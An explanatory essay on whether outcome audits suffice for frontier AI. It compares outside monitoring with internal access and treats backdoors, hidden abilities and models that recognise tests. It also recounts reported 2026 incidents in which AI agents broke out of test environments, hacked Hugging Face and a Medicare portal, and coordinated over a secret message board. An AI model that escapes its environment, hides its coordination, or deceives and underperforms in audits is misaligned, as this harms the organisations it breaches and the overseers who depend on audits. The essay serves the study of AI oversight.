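Records of real decisions avoid much of this problem. A company can easily change its answers to an auditor's test, because they don't affect who gets a job. But if its hiring records are accurate, it can make its selection rates equal only by selecting people at equal rates, which is what the audit is supposed to encourage.

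Godinot and colleagues' formula shows why capacity matters less when an auditor has every decision a system made last year. The share covered is then 100% in both groups, so the width of the range is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, and no model, however large, can change last year's gap. If the provider switches models, the new model's decisions will appear in the next set of records. This protection depends on having all the decisions and continuing to collect them, because a sample leaves some cases unexamined and the gap could change from one year to the next.

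Records can still be false or incomplete. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite a Meta data-sharing programme in which researchers found inconsistencies in the data Meta provided. An employer could also omit a group of applicants or describe an automated rejection as a recruiter's decision. Auditors need some evidence that the company doesn't control, such as applicants' own rejection emails or, in criminal justice, public court records. Comparing even a random sample of these with the company's files could reveal missing or altered cases.

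Real records also can't replace every paired test, because two real applicants are rarely identical apart from their race. The most secure paired test goes through the normal application process, as Kline and colleagues' did. An employer that doesn't know which applicants are invented can't treat them differently without also affecting real people. But this is slow, and some screening tools make it especially difficult. To test pymetrics this way, an auditor would need invented CVs and also people or software to play its games.

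## Does the approach hold for the most capable AI systems?

A complete record of decisions works well for a hiring tool, which makes one kind of decision about a known list of people. The most capable AI systems, often called *frontier* systems, answer questions on almost any subject, write software, and work as *agents*, carrying out long tasks by taking one action after another on a computer. Nobody keeps a list of everyone such a system might affect, and researchers disagree about whether outcomes are still enough to judge it.

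### The case for watching outcomes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can control very capable AI without understanding how it reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that people should worry about a system's power to change the world rather than its intelligence. People can limit and watch that power from outside by auditing the system periodically, monitoring it as it runs, giving it access only to what it needs, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

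Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse is the strongest reason to look at effects instead of the model. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. The model's task is to write a persuasive email, which a marketing department would also ask for. The request is harmful because of the criminal's plan, which is not part of the prompt, so an auditor could understand every weight and still not find the harm. They therefore want the main defences, such as filters that catch suspicious emails and browsers that block fake websites, to be where the harm would arrive. These work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email.

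They also expect small failures to come before large ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

Self-driving cars are the main example of how this can work. Of the four companies compared, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, but crashes are very plain outcomes, and people can tell which company's car crashed without examining a neural network.

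With social media, by contrast, researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, because tracing a social problem to a product is very hard. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. This is an important concession, and they respond by proposing to collect evidence early, including through mandatory reports of harm and legal protection for whistleblowers. The scheme that Dai, Raji and their colleagues propose for pooling users' reports after release would be one way to do this.

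### Hidden abilities and rare triggers

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on outputs. They point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the auditor makes further assumptions. The formula for comparing two groups relies on several such assumptions and covers only average behaviour, while Casper and colleagues are also concerned with a system's worst possible behaviour.

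For example, a model may have a *backdoor*, meaning it behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, so an auditor who tries them at random has practically no chance of finding it.

Training can also hide an ability without removing it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues cite research in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the refusal training. An auditor with only black-box access might see nothing but refusals and miss abilities that retraining a copy of the model could reveal.

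They also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. Access to the activations would let the auditor train a second program to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If that program fails, the chatbot probably doesn't represent that information and so can't act on it, even in conversations the auditor never tried.

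This is better evidence than a set of harmless conversations, but it isn't proof, because the second program may have missed the information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly. An auditor who can examine a model's internals has more ways to find a problem, but can't yet rule one out.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts examine not just a developer's models but the whole organization, including its internal use of AI, its records of safety decisions and what its staff say. One reason is that a company may keep its most dangerous systems for its own use, so nobody outside can test them. Another is that more capable systems may deliberately give misleading answers or underperform.

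Models can also detect when they are being tested. Those in Vohra and Ravikiran's study usually did when the comparison was undisguised. A model may therefore behave well in an audit and differently in real use, even if its provider is honest.

### When the figures improve and the world gets worse

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slower kind of failure, in which institutions increasingly pursue whatever they can measure. He expects this because he expects machine learning to make people much better at tasks with quickly measurable results than at other tasks. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and measure which works. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the advice was good.

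One of his examples is a police force that reduces complaints. At first it might do this through better policing, but eventually it might hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. In a hypothetical city, police wrongly arrest 1,000 people a year and 30% of them complain, producing 300 complaints. Some years later, police wrongly arrest 1,500 people a year but only 10% complain, producing 150 complaints. An auditor who relies on complaints would report an improvement, even though wrongful arrests have risen by half.

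People can correct a bad measure once they notice it. But Christiano worries that AI systems will eventually run so much of society, and influence so many of the measurements, that people can no longer keep up. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

The second half of the essay considers systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would do well on any test of good behaviour, because it would gain influence by passing. It might cause trouble only once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. If people are good at fixing small problems, they may get no medium-sized warning before then.

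Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, and that any precise account of a catastrophe is very unlikely to be right. His essay has no data. But OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, was a small version of the first problem because it did well in the company's trial. Users quickly noticed the flattery, which also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

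### Can a clean record settle the question?

*Misaligned* AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by such AI a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research might show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers, in early 2025, gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

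The comparison is an argument against relying on outcomes, however, because the astronomers measured the asteroid's path instead of waiting to count impacts. Suppose someone thinks a technology is equally likely to have no chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster or a 1% chance each year. At 1% a year, ten years would pass without a disaster about 90% of the time. So a decade without one should lower their probability that the technology is dangerous only from 50% to about 47%. Under the rule of three, ruling out a rare harm already takes many observations, and in this case even the first harm observed would be unrecoverable.

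Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't rely on outcomes alone either. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and count the ability to examine a system's internals as one of the defenders' advantages. The remaining disagreement is about how much to do before anyone has seen the harm. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of their theses, including the claim that people can separate speculative risks from others and give them lower priority. It also argues that controlling AI isn't enough if the AI isn't aligned with what people want.

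### Who noticed the breaches of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems, which gave both sides real cases to test their arguments against. The order in which people found out differed from case to case.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's systems | July | OpenAI, by 21 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
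| An Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, in August | The Australian government, in September |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, by July | The public, in July |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had detected an intrusion into part of its production systems earlier that week. The intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from start to finish, and it used AI to detect and analyse the attack. It had not determined which model powered the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

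This is good evidence that people can detect harm without understanding the system that caused it. Hugging Face didn't know which system it was, but it identified what the agents had reached and revoked the credentials while OpenAI was still investigating. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and heard that it already had. OpenAI (2026) published a statement about the incident on 21 July.

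CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. People outside the company would have had nothing to notice until the agents got out.

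According to Axios, OpenAI's investigation described the agents entering other outside systems as well. Hugging Face's own records could show only what had happened to Hugging Face. Sidhu and colleagues note more generally that signs of an incident can be scattered across several organisations, none of which can see them all.

The case is awkward for those who rely on monitoring after release, because the model that did most of the damage had not been released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as an internal research model being tested in cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to work reliably in less critical settings before anyone uses it in more critical ones. An internal evaluation is supposed to be a less critical setting, yet the model harmed another company during this one. They could fairly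 reply that the damage seems to have been limited and that OpenAI has since changed its safeguards, which is how learning from early failures is supposed to work.

Explaining the breach took information that only OpenAI had. The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), they concentrated on how the agents had used a secret message board to work together. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their analysis left out most of the period in which the behaviour had developed. An outsider would not have seen the agents' messages by querying the finished model or by inspecting its weights and activations. Casper and colleagues call access to a developer's records and internal findings "outside-the-box" access, and it was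 probably more useful here than access to the weights.

The Medicare incident is stronger evidence against relying on outcomes to detect harm. OpenAI learned of the June access about two months afterwards, and the Australian government learned of it about a month after that, which suggests the government had not detected the access itself. Anthropic's disclosure in July also came up to three months after the earliest breaches.

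These cases can't show what share of such incidents is detected, because nobody can count the undetected ones. They suggest that detection depends heavily on the victim. Hugging Face is a technology company with the tools to investigate an attack by AI agents. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the organisations with weak defences. They also concede that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt new technology, which happens slowly. They propose helping weaker organisations find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

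### When it takes an expert to judge the outcome

People did not need to follow the agents' opaque reasoning to see that an intruder had taken credentials. An audit is much harder when judging the outcome takes expert work.

Suppose a model rewrites 50,000 lines of a bank's payment software. The new version passes every test and customers notice nothing, but it may still contain a weakness that causes no loss until a thief finds it. So someone has to read the code to find the weakness before then.

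An auditor needs the same number of cases however long the code is, but longer code takes more time to judge. Comparing how often two models introduce serious flaws, to within five percentage points, requires 3,506 changes from each model by the conservative formula. If an expert spends two hours on each change, the comparison takes one person about seven years of full-time work. If the changes are long enough to take two working days each, it takes about 56 years. The audit is then no longer complexity-agnostic in practice, because more capable models tend to get longer and harder tasks.

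Experts also miss flaws. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes contain a serious flaw and reviewers find 10 of them, so the measured rate is 1% when the true rate is 4%. If a newer model writes more convincing code, reviewers might find fewer flaws even though there are more of them. This is another instance of Christiano's problem.

An auditor can estimate how many flaws reviewers miss by planting some for them to find. If a system has 40 real flaws and reviewers find ten of them, along with ten of 40 planted ones, the auditor can infer that they probably found about a quarter of the real flaws and correctly estimate a total of 40. But the planted flaws have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier and reviewers catch 20 of them, the auditor will estimate that there are only 20 real flaws.

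Another method is to have two people review the same code separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds ten, and three appear on both lists. The second reviewer found a quarter of the first reviewer's flaws, so they probably found a quarter of all flaws:

total flaws ≈ (12 × 10) / 3 = 40

This estimate assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If both tend to miss the same kinds of flaw, their lists will overlap more. With six flaws in common, the estimate falls to 20. An auditor who uses two copies of the same AI model as reviewers should therefore expect to underestimate the total number of flaws.

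A long mathematical proof is also hard to judge, but if someone writes it in a formal language, a computer program can check every step, however strange the reasoning that produced it. An expert then only has to check that the statement proved is the one people wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor note that developers already use similar methods to verify that AI-generated code meets its specification. But the specification can leave something out, so software that provably sends every payment to the right account might still reveal customers' balances.

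Most complicated work has no such checker. If a government adopts an economic plan that a model wrote, the results may take years to appear, and many other things will have influenced them. Brundage and colleagues expect AI systems to solve problems in ways that people find hard to understand even when they can read the models' written reasoning. An auditor might then see both the reasoning and the outcome and still be unable to tell whether the work was good.

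### Which harms fall on which side?

The harms that frontier systems might cause vary in visibility and in how much time they leave to respond. The table sorts the main ones by how well outcomes can reveal them.

| Harm | What outcomes can reveal |
|---|---|
| A chatbot gives bad advice that users can recognise | The problem, often quickly, from users' reports |
| An agent breaks into a company that monitors its systems | The breach and some of the damage, but usually not the cause |
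| An agent enters a system whose owner doesn't notice | Little, unless the developer checks its own records and tells the owner |
| A model leaves a serious flaw in a large code change | Nothing until the flaw causes trouble, unless a reviewer finds it first |
| A model has a dangerous ability or trigger that ordinary use never brings out | Nothing until someone brings it out |
| An institution's figures improve while it serves people worse | The decline, if someone has a measure that the institution can't influence |
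| Automated systems fail in a way that people can't recover from | The failure, too late to prevent it |

Better design can make some of these harms easier to detect, limit or undo. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest making an AI system's important actions reversible, so that people can undo mistakes they find. Limiting an agent's access reduces the damage it can do before anyone notices. Requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do would help developers warn the owner of a system that an agent has entered.

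For the last row, the case for checks before use is stronger than the case for fines afterwards, but researchers disagree about how well such checks can work. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks are too difficult to identify in advance. They prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues reply that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested AI systems before release and found safety issues that developers then fixed.

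Finding some problems falls far short of ruling out the worst ones. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. They say the best current practice reaches only the first level and the top two are not yet feasible.
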